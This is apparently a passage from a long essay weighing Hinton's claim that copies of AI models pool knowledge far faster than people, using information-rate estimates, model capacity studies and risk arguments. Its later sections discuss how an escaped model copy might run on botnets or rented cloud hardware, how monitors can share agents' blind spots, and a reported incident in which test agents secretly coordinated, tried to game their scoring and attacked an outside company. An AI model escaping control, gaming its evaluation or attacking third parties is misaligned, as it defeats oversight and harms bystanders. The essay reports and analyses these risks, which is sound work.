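His figure of 100 bits for a sentence is reasonable. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) estimates that speech in 17 languages conveys information at similar rates, about 39 bits a second. The estimate comes from recordings of 170 people reading short texts aloud. It multiplies the number of syllables per second by the information per syllable, which was estimated from written text. A Basque syllable conveys 4.8 bits on average and a Vietnamese one 8.0, but people speak faster in languages with less informative syllables. At 39 bits a second, a 100-bit sentence takes 2.6 seconds to say. A trillion bits would take about 800 years of talking without a break, while a 10-gigabit network link can carry them in 100 seconds.

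Both figures in this comparison are rough. Hinton's trillion bits is based on one bit per weight, though developers commonly use 16. The speech figure overstates how much a listener learns, because Coupé and colleagues left out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds and accounted for how predictable syllables are only within a word. After "once upon a", a listener learns almost nothing from the word "time", but their method counts it as though many other words could have followed.

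Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, correct for this with a 1951 estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that English text contains only about 1 bit per character for a reader who has seen the preceding text. A fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, at five characters a word, therefore produces 10 bits a second. A speaker at 160 words a minute produces 13, and would need about 2,400 years to convey the trillion bits.

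People take in information at similar speeds. A memory champion studied a shuffled deck of cards for 12.74 seconds and could then recall its order. A deck has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 226 bits, or 18 a second. Another champion memorized 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second. Zheng and Meister settle on 10 bits a second as a general figure for human behavior, but some of the rates they list are well above it, such as 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognizing objects. Their figure is best treated as a rough estimate that could be several times too low for some activities.

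If people take in information about as slowly as they express it, a faster connection to the brain would not help much. Elon Musk has said that his company Neuralink aims to connect brains to computers at high speed because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead. The implants they describe were slower, including one that turned imagined handwriting into text at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

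People also follow only one train of thought at a time. Meister told the magazine that human slowness would be less puzzling if people had a thousand parallel thoughts, each at 10 bits a second. A company that runs a thousand copies of a model can have them read a thousand different texts at once. So Hinton is right that people share knowledge through a far narrower channel than copies do, but it doesn't follow that the copies learn ten billion times as fast.

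### Bits sent and things learned

The figures for people and for copies measure different things. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the 10 bits a second measure how quickly a person removes uncertainty about a task's outcome. When someone types, pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not, because the text stays the same. Hinton's figure for the copies includes everything they transmit.

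The result is very different if we count everything people take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million color-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits a second. At that rate, one eye takes in about a trillion bits during ten minutes of looking out of a window, and most of that information is never stored in memory.

Much of what copies send one another is just as dispensable. In *Deep Gradient Compression*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2018) had each processor send only its largest gradients and add up the small ones until they were large enough to send. For a standard image-recognition network, this shrank each exchange from 97 megabytes to 0.35 without making the trained network less accurate.

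Reinforcement learning is an extreme case. A model attempts a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* argues that each attempt supplies very little information. The model may write thousands of tokens to solve a math problem, but the training signal is only whether the answer was right, which is about one bit.

In the company's experiment, a Llama model with 8 billion weights made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems and received one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, which at the same rate would supply 5.3 million bits. A person speaking at 39 bits a second could convey that much in about 38 hours. Sending changes to all 8 billion Llama weights, at 16 bits each, would take 128 billion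 bits, about 400,000 times as many as the Llama model received in training.

Thinking Machines tested the argument with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to a model's fixed weights. With the smallest addition it tried, 3 million weights, the model learned math as well as when training could change all 8 billion. *TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta, reports that a Qwen model with 7 billion weights reached 91 percent on grade-school math problems after reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, they come to 208 bits, about as much information as two of Hinton's sentences.

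The estimate of one bit per attempt depends on how hard the task is and how the attempt is graded. An attempt yields a full bit only if success and failure are equally likely. If the model already succeeds 99 percent of the time, the average attempt yields 0.08 bits. A grader that marks every step would supply more. Ordinary training on text supplies far more, because it checks the model's prediction against the right answer at every token. Thinking Machines estimates that when each attempt is thousands of tokens long, a model absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token from reinforcement learning as from ordinary training. The small additions ran out of capacity when the company trained them on large collections of text, so it could not compress everything a model learns as much as it compressed the math updates.

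A small message can still make a large difference, because the receiver supplies most of the knowledge or computation needed to use it. The 13 numbers would be useless to a model that knew no mathematics. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in its first math experiments because their original training had included material that improves math performance, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. Speech also relies on what the listener knows. A driver who hears "The bridge is closed" can work out a new route if they know the town. The rules of chess fit on one page, and a program that knows only those rules can become a champion by playing against itself.

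A more informative comparison is how much people and models have learned in the end, though this is also hard to measure.

### What models and brains hold

Much of the space in a file of weights holds no knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. The models stored about 2 bits of that information per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns and so can only be memorized. They found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight.

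Other calculations give much higher figures for the information a model holds. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts GPT-4 at about 30 trillion bits, assuming it has a trillion weights. That is close to the size of a file that stores each weight in 32 bits. The experiments suggest that the weights hold about a tenth as much information.

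The classic estimate for people comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer's *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). He used experiments on reading and on memory for pictures to estimate how much people retain per second, then added this up over a lifetime and allowed for forgetting. The total was about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Zheng and Meister instead calculate an upper limit. Someone who memorized 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting anything, would store about 30 billion bits.

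| | Bits | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights, from Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 trillion | Large models store as much per weight as small ones, and training repeats each fact often |
| Model with a trillion weights, from Morris and colleagues | 3.6 trillion | Models can store as much useful knowledge as random data |
| One person, Landauer | 1 billion | Memory tests capture what people know |
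| One person, Zheng and Meister | 30 billion | People learn little that they do not consciously notice |
| One brain's synapses, Zheng and Meister | 500 trillion | Each of 100 trillion synapses can store 5 bits independently of the others |

These estimates allow a rough check of Hinton's claim that chatbots know thousands of times more than any one person. By Landauer's estimate, a trillion-weight model filled to capacity would hold 2,000 to 3,600 times as much as a person, close to Hinton's claim. By Zheng and Meister's upper limit for a person, it would hold roughly 70 to 120 times as much. Both calculations compare what a model could store with what a person has stored, and neither measures how useful the knowledge is.

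The assumption about unconscious learning is the most doubtful. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister reply to this kind of objection with experiments on kittens that grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw edges only at angles within a range of about 40 degrees, instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganized to match. Learning that the range had shrunk by a factor of 4.5 takes only about 2 bits (log₂ 4.5).

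The kitten example shows that a visible change in the brain can require very little information. But the example involves a simple statistic that is nearly the same across the visual field. Walking on ice or judging a friend's mood from her voice may involve many more separate facts, though nobody has counted them.

### More knowledge in fewer connections

Hinton also claims that models make better use of their connections. In a lecture summarized on Stellar Moments, he said GPT-5 has about 1 percent as many connection strengths as a human brain. The estimates in the table support him. A billion bits spread over 100 trillion synapses is one bit per 100,000 synapses, while language models stored 2 bits or more per weight in the experiments.

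He attributes this difference to backpropagation, which he thinks is better than the brain's way of learning at packing knowledge into few connections. According to Hg's *How will AI change the world?*, he also argues that tight packing forces a model to find deep analogies between different subjects. This argument has some merit, because a network with too little room to memorize a multiplication table can reduce its error by learning a rule that covers many entries, and such a rule may also work for numbers the network has never seen.

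But the brain's synapses may hold little because little information reaches them. Zheng and Meister note that the synapses could store about 10,000 times as much as a person needs to learn, which leaves plenty of room for wasteful methods. The small amount they hold therefore doesn't show that the brain is bad at packing information into them. To find out whether backpropagation is better than the brain's method, researchers would have to give both the same experience and the same number of connections. Nobody can run that experiment yet, because nobody knows how the brain adjusts its synapses.

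People learn from much less experience than AI systems do. The Oxford Martin calculation assumes that GPT-4 trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Someone who listened to speech at 160 words a minute for 16 hours a day, over 70 years, would hear about 4 billion words, or about 5 billion tokens. GPT-4's training data would be about 2,000 times as large, and people speak fluently long before they are 70.

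This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, which learned dozens of languages and a great deal of law, chemistry and programming that no single person learns. People also inherit part of what they need. According to Sohl-Dickstein's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, the whole human genome compresses to about 700 megabytes. That is too small to hold a large store of facts, but a small part of it could specify a good way to learn, just as a short program can specify how to train a huge network.

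Earlier learning also makes later learning faster. A woman who sees an okapi once and recognizes the next one has already spent years learning about animals. A trained language model can similarly pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, but storing a new fact in its weights takes many examples. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to see each fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per weight. After 100 repetitions, they stored about half as much.

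Pooling what copies of a model learn can make up for the model's need for more examples, if enough examples exist. Suppose a mechanic can learn to recognize an engine fault from one case, while a model needs a thousand. A thousand copies that each see one case can combine their gradients and learn as quickly as she does, after which every copy can recognize the fault. If the fault has occurred only three times anywhere, the copies have too few cases to learn from, but the mechanic can still learn to recognize it from one.

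### What a teacher can do

Hinton treats human teaching as a slow form of distillation. His example, at the conference Brown covered, was teaching someone quantum mechanics. But a good teacher does more than produce outputs for a student to imitate.

A student can learn more from a rule the teacher states than from many correct examples. Under the modern calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, unless it is divisible by 100 and not by 400. A student who hears this rule knows that 2100 will not be a leap year. A student who only imitates the teacher's answers might see every year from 1901 to 2099 correctly labeled, but all 199 examples would also fit the simpler rule that every fourth year is a leap year, so that student would probably get 2100 wrong.

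Students can also ask questions. Suppose a drug becomes harmful above some dose between 1 and 1,000 milligrams, and a doctor knows that dose. A student who asks whether 500 is safe, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, can find the exact dose in ten questions, because each answer halves the range. A student who watches the doctor accept or reject ten randomly chosen doses is left with a range of about 170 milligrams on average. Narrowing it down to a milligram or so would take around 2,000 random doses.

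Questions help the teacher too, by revealing what the student has misunderstood. A student who writes that ½ + ⅓ = ⅖ has added the tops and the bottoms, and the teacher can correct that one mistake instead of going through many more sums.

Language models can do all of this too. A chatbot can apply a new rule as soon as a user states it, and one model can question another. So different models, like people, can share knowledge in ways other than the slow imitation that Hinton describes. But a person who understands the leap-year rule may remember it for life, while a chatbot normally loses a new rule when the conversation ends.

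### Skills that people cannot put into words

Some knowledge is hard to teach in words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and observed that people know more than they can tell. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and an experienced doctor may notice that a patient looks ill before identifying a symptom.

Tacit knowledge matters even in laboratories, where people write a lot down. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied physicists trying to build a new type of laser that other laboratories already had working. He found none who had succeeded using written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, though some who had such contact still failed.

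The estimate of 10 bits a second leaves out much of this knowledge. For example, a pianist has to control how hard she presses each key because it changes the music, which isn't true of typing text. An apprentice learns such skills by practicing beside someone who has them, usually for years, and a master's skills are lost if she dies without apprentices.

Copying a model's weights preserves its skills whether or not anyone can describe them. If a robot-control model has learned how firmly to grip an egg, a second robot of the same build can grip eggs equally well using the same weights, even if no engineer can identify which weights are responsible. Ten thousand robots could have the skill as soon as they received the file. This is a much better argument for Hinton's third premise than the count of bits, because people can't transfer such a skill by talking, however long they talk. But the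 argument relies on copying, and merging two robots' different skills is much less reliable.

### Pooling without copying brains

Hinton's thousand students can benefit from one another's courses without sharing weights. After a few years, the group can answer questions about all thousand courses, as long as its members know whom to ask. In most human organizations, people likewise use one another's knowledge without each of them learning all of it. A surgery patient, for example, benefits from the knowledge of both the surgeon and the chemist who made the anesthetic, though neither could do the other's job.

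Writing lets people teach others they never meet. An author may spend ten years finding out what a reader can learn in ten hours. Thousands of people can read the book at once, even after the author has died. Tools let people use knowledge they have never learned. A driver can follow a satellite navigation system without understanding orbits, radio signals or how the system finds the shortest route.

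Institutions also select what to keep. In the interview that CEOInterviews quotes, Hinton described the averaging of weight changes as "Very democratic", because every copy's change counts. Science is less democratic. If a thousand mathematicians believe a conjecture and one finds a counterexample, the others can check it and change their minds, whereas a plain average would almost erase that mathematician's contribution. Courts, engineering standards and scientific journals can give one well-supported claim more weight than many unsupported ones, though they often make mistakes and can take years to correct them.

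Over generations, these methods produce cumulative culture, in which people build on what others have worked out. A ten-year-old can learn a notation and method for long division that took people many centuries to develop, without copying their brains or knowing their names.

People can therefore pool what they learn, but Hinton is right that they do it slowly. A new surgical technique can take years to spread from one hospital to the rest, and every new surgeon has to start with the basics. A developer, by contrast, can train a model once and run thousands of copies without training each one.

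Machines benefit from human culture as well. When Sohl-Dickstein compared the computation used to train a large model with what a brain does in a lifetime, someone in the audience suggested multiplying the human figure to account for evolution and for the world's 8 billion people. Sohl-Dickstein agreed that a person may benefit from evolution, but doubted that a person benefits from the other 8 billion people any more than a machine does. Language models learned most of their facts from text people wrote. When a chatbot answers questions on law, medicine and tax, most of its advantage over any one person comes from having read so much of what other people found out.

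## From fast knowledge transfer to danger

Hinton predicts that digital systems will know and do much more than people, and would then be hard to control. Kaj Sotala and Nick Bostrom made similar arguments about a decade earlier, and both included conditions that his popular statements leave out.

### Earlier accounts of digital advantages

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, compares minds by their optimization power, or general ability to achieve their goals. This power depends on allies and resources as well as intelligence. He thinks the main danger is that digital minds might together have more of it than humanity while pursuing very different goals. Copying can add to their power, but it doesn't explain why their goals would be bad for people.

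Sotala cites estimates that raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, and people typically take two or three decades to become productive. A copy of a digital mind can start work as soon as it has hardware to run on. He also expects digital minds to pass skills to one another as self-contained modules, "to the extent that skills can be modularized". The agents that learned 102 image-recognition tasks shared skills this way, but got worse at choosing the right module as their library grew.

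AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). One of them is very close to Hinton's image of 10,000 people who all know whatever one of them has learned. In Bostrom's version, a billion copies of a program could synchronize their databases periodically, so that each knows everything that any of them learned in the previous hour. Bostrom adds that this requires a common format, so it would not work between just any two machine minds. A database can keep a fact that only one copy found, whereas averaging weights would dilute it.

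In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also count speed and copying among the advantages of machines over brains. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI gets its weights onto computers that its developer does not control. They think such a system would be hostile because of how it is made, not because it can copy itself. They argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot reliably choose what the systems end up wanting.

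In a review of Sotala's paper on the website of the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher coined the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that AI could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. A long list of advantages does not show that they are decisive. Computers have been billions of times faster than people at arithmetic for decades, and that speed alone has not given them power over anyone.

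Copying and pooling support at least four arguments for danger. These arguments rely on different assumptions, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

| Argument | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Copies that pool what they learn outgrow human experts | The copies learn different things, pooling preserves them, and more experience produces more skill |
| A skilled system can multiply as fast as computers allow | One copy can do the work, hardware is available, and many copies can divide the work |
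| A model with backups outlives any one machine | Someone, or the model itself, can reach a backup and run it |
| A flaw or a dangerous skill spreads to every copy | The copies behave alike, and nobody can correct or withdraw all of them |

### Ten thousand copies and ten thousand experts

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 200 days a year, for 35 years sees 140,000 patients. Ten thousand copies of a medical model, each seeing 20 patients a day, would see 200,000 on their first day. A model trained on all these cases might recognize patterns that no single doctor sees enough patients to notice.

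This is plausible for common illnesses, if the developer can collect the records and soon finds out which diagnoses were right. It is less plausible for a treatment whose effects take ten years to appear, because seeing a million patients a day does not shorten that wait. Rare illnesses also supply too few cases to learn from.

Even after the copies have learned a great deal, they provide less expertise than their number would suggest. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave language models requests with no single right answer. Individual models kept repeating themselves, and models from different companies gave very similar answers. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver.

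Models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong answers, they would have agreed a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Copies of a single model presumably make even more similar errors.

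A standard formula from statistics shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as next year's wheat harvest. Their errors are about equally large, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

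independent experts. If ρ is 0.1, then 10,000 experts are worth about 10 independent ones. If it is 0.5, they are worth about 2. Adding more experts never raises the figure above 1/ρ.

A developer can make copies less alike by giving them different documents, tools or instructions. Similarity also matters less when answers are easy to check, because one right answer is then enough. If a model finds a certain proof in one attempt out of 1,000, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 99.995 percent chance of finding it at least once. But if the proof depends on an idea that the model never tries, all 10,000 attempts will fail. Large numbers of copies should therefore help a lot in programming and mathematics, where computers can check much of the work, and much less in forecasting or politics.

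Because copies are similar, they may not overtake human experts as quickly as their numbers suggest, but their similarity is also dangerous, especially when people use one copy to check another. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one case out of 100, and an independent checker misses one mistake out of 100. A mistake then goes uncaught in only one case in 10,000. If the checker is instead a copy with the same blind spot for half of the model's mistakes, one goes uncaught in about one case in 200. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a checker from another company would help less than one might expect.

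### How fast a skilled system can multiply

Copying can be dangerous even if the copies never learn anything from one another. Once a company has trained a model that can do the work of a skilled programmer or break into computer systems, it can run thousands of copies the same day.

The usual objection is that every running copy needs expensive hardware. Sotala accepts this and says the number of digital minds depends mainly on the available hardware, much as the number of people depends on food and medicine. Following the economist Robin Hanson, he adds that another copy pays only while it earns more than it costs to run.

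But a company that has just trained a large model already owns a lot of hardware. If it trained a trillion-weight model on 100,000 processors and each copy needs 25 to run, the company can run 4,000 copies as soon as training ends. Sotala discusses a similar possibility, which he calls a hardware overhang. If hardware improves faster than software, the first digital minds might have far more computing power available than they need.

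More copies speed up a project only if they can divide the work. Sotala quotes Amdahl's law, a formula for the speedup that *n* processors achieve when they can share a fraction *f* of a program's work:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

The same reasoning applies to copies of a model. If they can divide 90 percent of the work on a project among themselves, 10,000 copies finish it about 10 times as fast as one, and a million copies are hardly any faster. The remaining 10 percent might be an experiment that has to finish before anyone can plan the next one. More copies can still work on more projects at once, as Sotala notes about parallel computing in general.

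AI companies are the best place to look for such effects. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development that month, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic said that Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work the company measured.

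METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, then spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR thought that AI assistance explained much of the speedup and was confident that growth in computing power for training did not. The uncertainty is considerable. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

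METR also warned that the speedup might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade, which tend to be tidier than real work. Outsiders can do little to check the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other companies go faster too. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

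Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In a document dated 9 November 2026, the company judged, with stated uncertainty, that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model had not met the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market launch, it declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true. The first was about a single model, while the filing was based on the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Anthropic has therefore not reported that the models it was already using had doubled the pace of its research.

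A doubling would fit ten years of a field's progress into five, but it is a very small effect for 30,000 agents if each is worth close to one additional researcher. Amdahl's law may explain this. If agents did half of the research instantly and the other half went no faster than before, research would go twice as fast, however many agents there were. The speedup would then grow mainly as agents took over more kinds of work, and only a little as their number rose. According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that conclusion. Public evidence is not enough to determine how much of the speedup came from the number of agents and how much from better models.

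### Backups and escaped copies

Hinton is right that a digital intelligence can survive the loss of its hardware, but whether this is dangerous depends on who has the backups. A developer that holds every backup and can keep them all secure can make sure that none of them runs again. Backups even make AI safer in one respect, because engineers can go back to an earlier version when a new one misbehaves.

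The danger arises when the developer cannot reach a copy. A thief might have taken it, or a capable model might have copied itself to other machines. Sotala discussed the second possibility in 2012, comparing it to botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge. The highest estimate he cites for a botnet's size is 350,000 machines. He estimated that a digital mind that took over as many computers as the most successful criminals of the time could run 12,000 copies of itself.

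His estimate assumes that a mind needs 10¹³ operations a second and that home computers will become 100 times as powerful as they were then. It starts from Folding@home, a project that pools the spare computing power of volunteers. With 290,000 active machines, it reached about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3.4 billion per machine. Multiplying this by 100 gives 340 billion per machine, so 350,000 machines could perform about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, enough for 12,000 minds.

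This calculation covers only processing speed. A trillion-weight model also needs about 2 terabytes of memory, so each home computer could hold only a small part of it. The computers would have to exchange intermediate results over slow connections for every word the model produced. A botnet of home computers is therefore poorly suited to running the largest current models, although smaller models and copies at lower precision need much less memory.

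Sotala also notes that a digital mind could buy hardware legitimately if it had money. Cloud companies rent out the right kind of processors, and this seems a more practical way for an escaped copy to run. But renting leaves records, and the cloud company can switch the processors off. Investigators would still have to find out which customer was running the copy, and repeat the search if it had moved to another provider. This gets harder as more companies and countries are involved.

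Backups also make the threat of shutting down a copy less effective. Sotala discusses a suggestion by Carl Shulman, a researcher on the future of AI, about uploads, which are hypothetical digital versions of human minds. An upload with many copies may accept its own deletion as long as other copies survive, and so be ready to make large sacrifices for the group. An AI system might behave the same way, although having copies doesn't guarantee it.

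### When every copy has the same flaw

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ a doctor who makes a certain dangerous mistake with 1 percent of patients, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated. If a patient with the same symptoms arrives at every hospital, about 10 of the 1,000 patients will be harmed. Now suppose all the hospitals use copies of one model, which also makes the mistake with 1 percent of patients, but always for the same combination of symptoms. On most days none of the 1,000 patients will be harmed, but all of them might be on a day when that combination is going around. The average number of patients harmed is the same in both cases, but a disaster on this scale is practically impossible with the independent doctors.

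Someone who discovers such a flaw can also exploit it wherever the model runs. A sentence that tricks one copy into revealing private data will probably work on the others too. By contrast, a criminal who has worked out how to deceive one bank clerk usually has to start again with the next.

Corrections can spread as easily as flaws. Retraining 1,000 doctors takes years, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace the weights for all its users within hours. For ordinary flaws that someone notices quickly, this may well make AI systems safer than people. But the developer has to find the flaw first. In 2025, Anthropic took weeks to trace server faults that made Claude give worse answers, even though users were complaining. A flaw that appears only in response to a secret trigger might produce no complaints until somebody uses the trigger. Some flaws can also pass to other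 models through the kind of hidden transfer that gives a student model a preference for owls, so replacing the original model may not remove them all.

Corrections also reach only the copies that the developer controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version. A hospital will probably install a corrected version, but a criminal who wants the dangerous skill will not. People with the weights can also train the model further to remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and nobody can recall the modified copies.

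Publishing weights also has benefits. Independent researchers can look for flaws that the developer missed, and defenders of computer systems get the same tools as attackers. Whether the benefits outweigh the risks depends on the skill. A software company can fix a weakness that a public model finds, but there may be no comparable fix for a new way to make a biological weapon. For skills whose harms may have no fix, the fact that nobody can withdraw the copies is a strong argument against releasing the weights, even if the copies can't pool what they learn.

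### Common weights and common aims

People in large groups often fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit. Sotala draws on the economist Mancur Olson, who explained this in 1965. A group's success benefits everyone in it, including those who did nothing, and each person's contribution is too small to make much difference, so each has a reason to let the others do the work. Sotala argues that copies of one digital mind might not have this problem if they shared a goal and did not care which of them survived. Bostrom calls such a group a "copy clan".

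However, copies with the same weights can have different aims. If a buyer and a seller use copies of the same model to negotiate the price of a house, one copy tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. The instructions and documents that a copy receives can affect its behavior as much as its weights do. Even copies with identical instructions can compete if each is trying to complete its own task and they all need the same processor. Sotala similarly concedes that uploads might not cooperate any better than people do now, in which case copying them could be a disadvantage.

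It is also misleading to compare a group of copies with one person. Sotala mentions James Bach's argument that companies, governments and churches are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, and that AI would make them only somewhat more so. Sotala replies that organizations become less efficient as they grow and that small interest groups inside them can take over their goals. Copies that shared a goal would avoid much of this, but researchers have to observe them to find out whether they do.

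### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total.

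A mistake in the test made some of the tasks impossible, and the agents with these tasks began looking for other ways to get a passing score. Over about five days they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, at first mostly requests for help and later mostly information and ideas for cheating. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was apparently meant mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

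The agents divided up the work. One became a coordinator and gave out hundreds of assignments, partly because it saw "too many duplicate efforts". Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to it. Unlike Olson's free riders, some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would produce information for the rest. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

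The agents shared text rather than weights, so each newcomer had to read what the others had written. They ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, so they were not a copy clan. They had a common aim because many had impossible tasks and all faced the same scoring system. At least one agent, however, concluded that the operation was malicious and refused to take part.

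The incident therefore supports the simpler worry that many capable agents can coordinate through ordinary messages faster than people notice, but it gives little support to the idea that sharing weights makes AI dangerous. The attack began less than three days after the first message on the main channel. Human hackers also coordinate through messages, but they would have struggled to assemble a group of 700 that quickly.

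It is also an example of a shared mistake. The agents had read a published paper about the test and concluded that the scoring system would check how they had found their answers. Hundreds of them therefore spent days trying to get around a safeguard that, as far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not set up, and they harmed an outside company in the process. A group of independent experts might have included more people who questioned the assumption.

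Wijk and colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. These limits make the exact counts uncertain but don't cast doubt on the central finding that agents meant to be isolated worked together on an attack.

Developers can watch AI agents much more closely than employers can watch people. Anthropic screens every action of the agents on its main platform before it takes effect. In August 2026 it made more than a billion of these screening decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Mint adds that a second system, which reviews agents' past actions, flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review. People look at about 50 of them. So monitoring many agents depends heavily on other automated systems,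 and it will fail in the same places as the agents if the monitors share their blind spots.

### Motive and means

Knowledge alone gives a system neither a reason to harm people nor the ability to do it. Learning everything in the medical literature, including how poisons work, does not give a model the goal of poisoning anyone. Even if it had that goal, it could not act on it without tools, network access or someone willing to follow its advice.

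Hinton's argument about motive, that gaining control is a useful subgoal, fits the July incident better than his argument about copying does. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and there is no sign that harming the company was their goal. They aimed for a passing score, and attacking an outsider became a step towards it. But cheating on a test for a few days is very different from a lasting attempt to take control from people, and the incident cannot show how a much more capable system would behave.

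More capable models need not be immediately dangerous either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Developers and their customers are giving AI agents more permissions to act, such as running programs, spending money and sending messages. They have a commercial reason to do so, because agents with these permissions are much more useful than ones that can only answer questions. A permission given to one agent is also easy to give to thousands of others running the same model. Limiting what each agent may do would reduce the danger even if nobody could slow the spread of knowledge between agents, but it would also make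 them less useful.

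## The charge that the case rests on anecdote

Many critics of AI risk say that the case for it consists of stories and opinions. When they say this about Hinton, they may mean any of four things:

- His examples are only illustrations. The thousand students who each take one course explain what he means by pooling, but explaining a claim does not support it.
- Nobody has measured what he describes, such as how much more a chatbot knows than a person.
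- Nothing could prove him wrong, because he can always say that the dangerous systems have yet to arrive.
- People believe him because he is a famous scientist with a Nobel Prize.

Each complaint needs its own answer. Measuring chatbots' knowledge well, for example, would not help us predict whether people will lose control of them.

### What kind of support Hinton offers

An anecdote, strictly speaking, is a report of a single event. The cognitive scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to evidence of this kind in columns by Thomas Friedman of the *New York Times*, according to The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI*. Friedman had written about AI "teaching itself" new languages, and Mitchell replied that training data explained such cases. Nobody can debunk Hinton's thousand students in this way, because he never claimed that they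 exist. His support for the claims about knowledge sharing is more varied:
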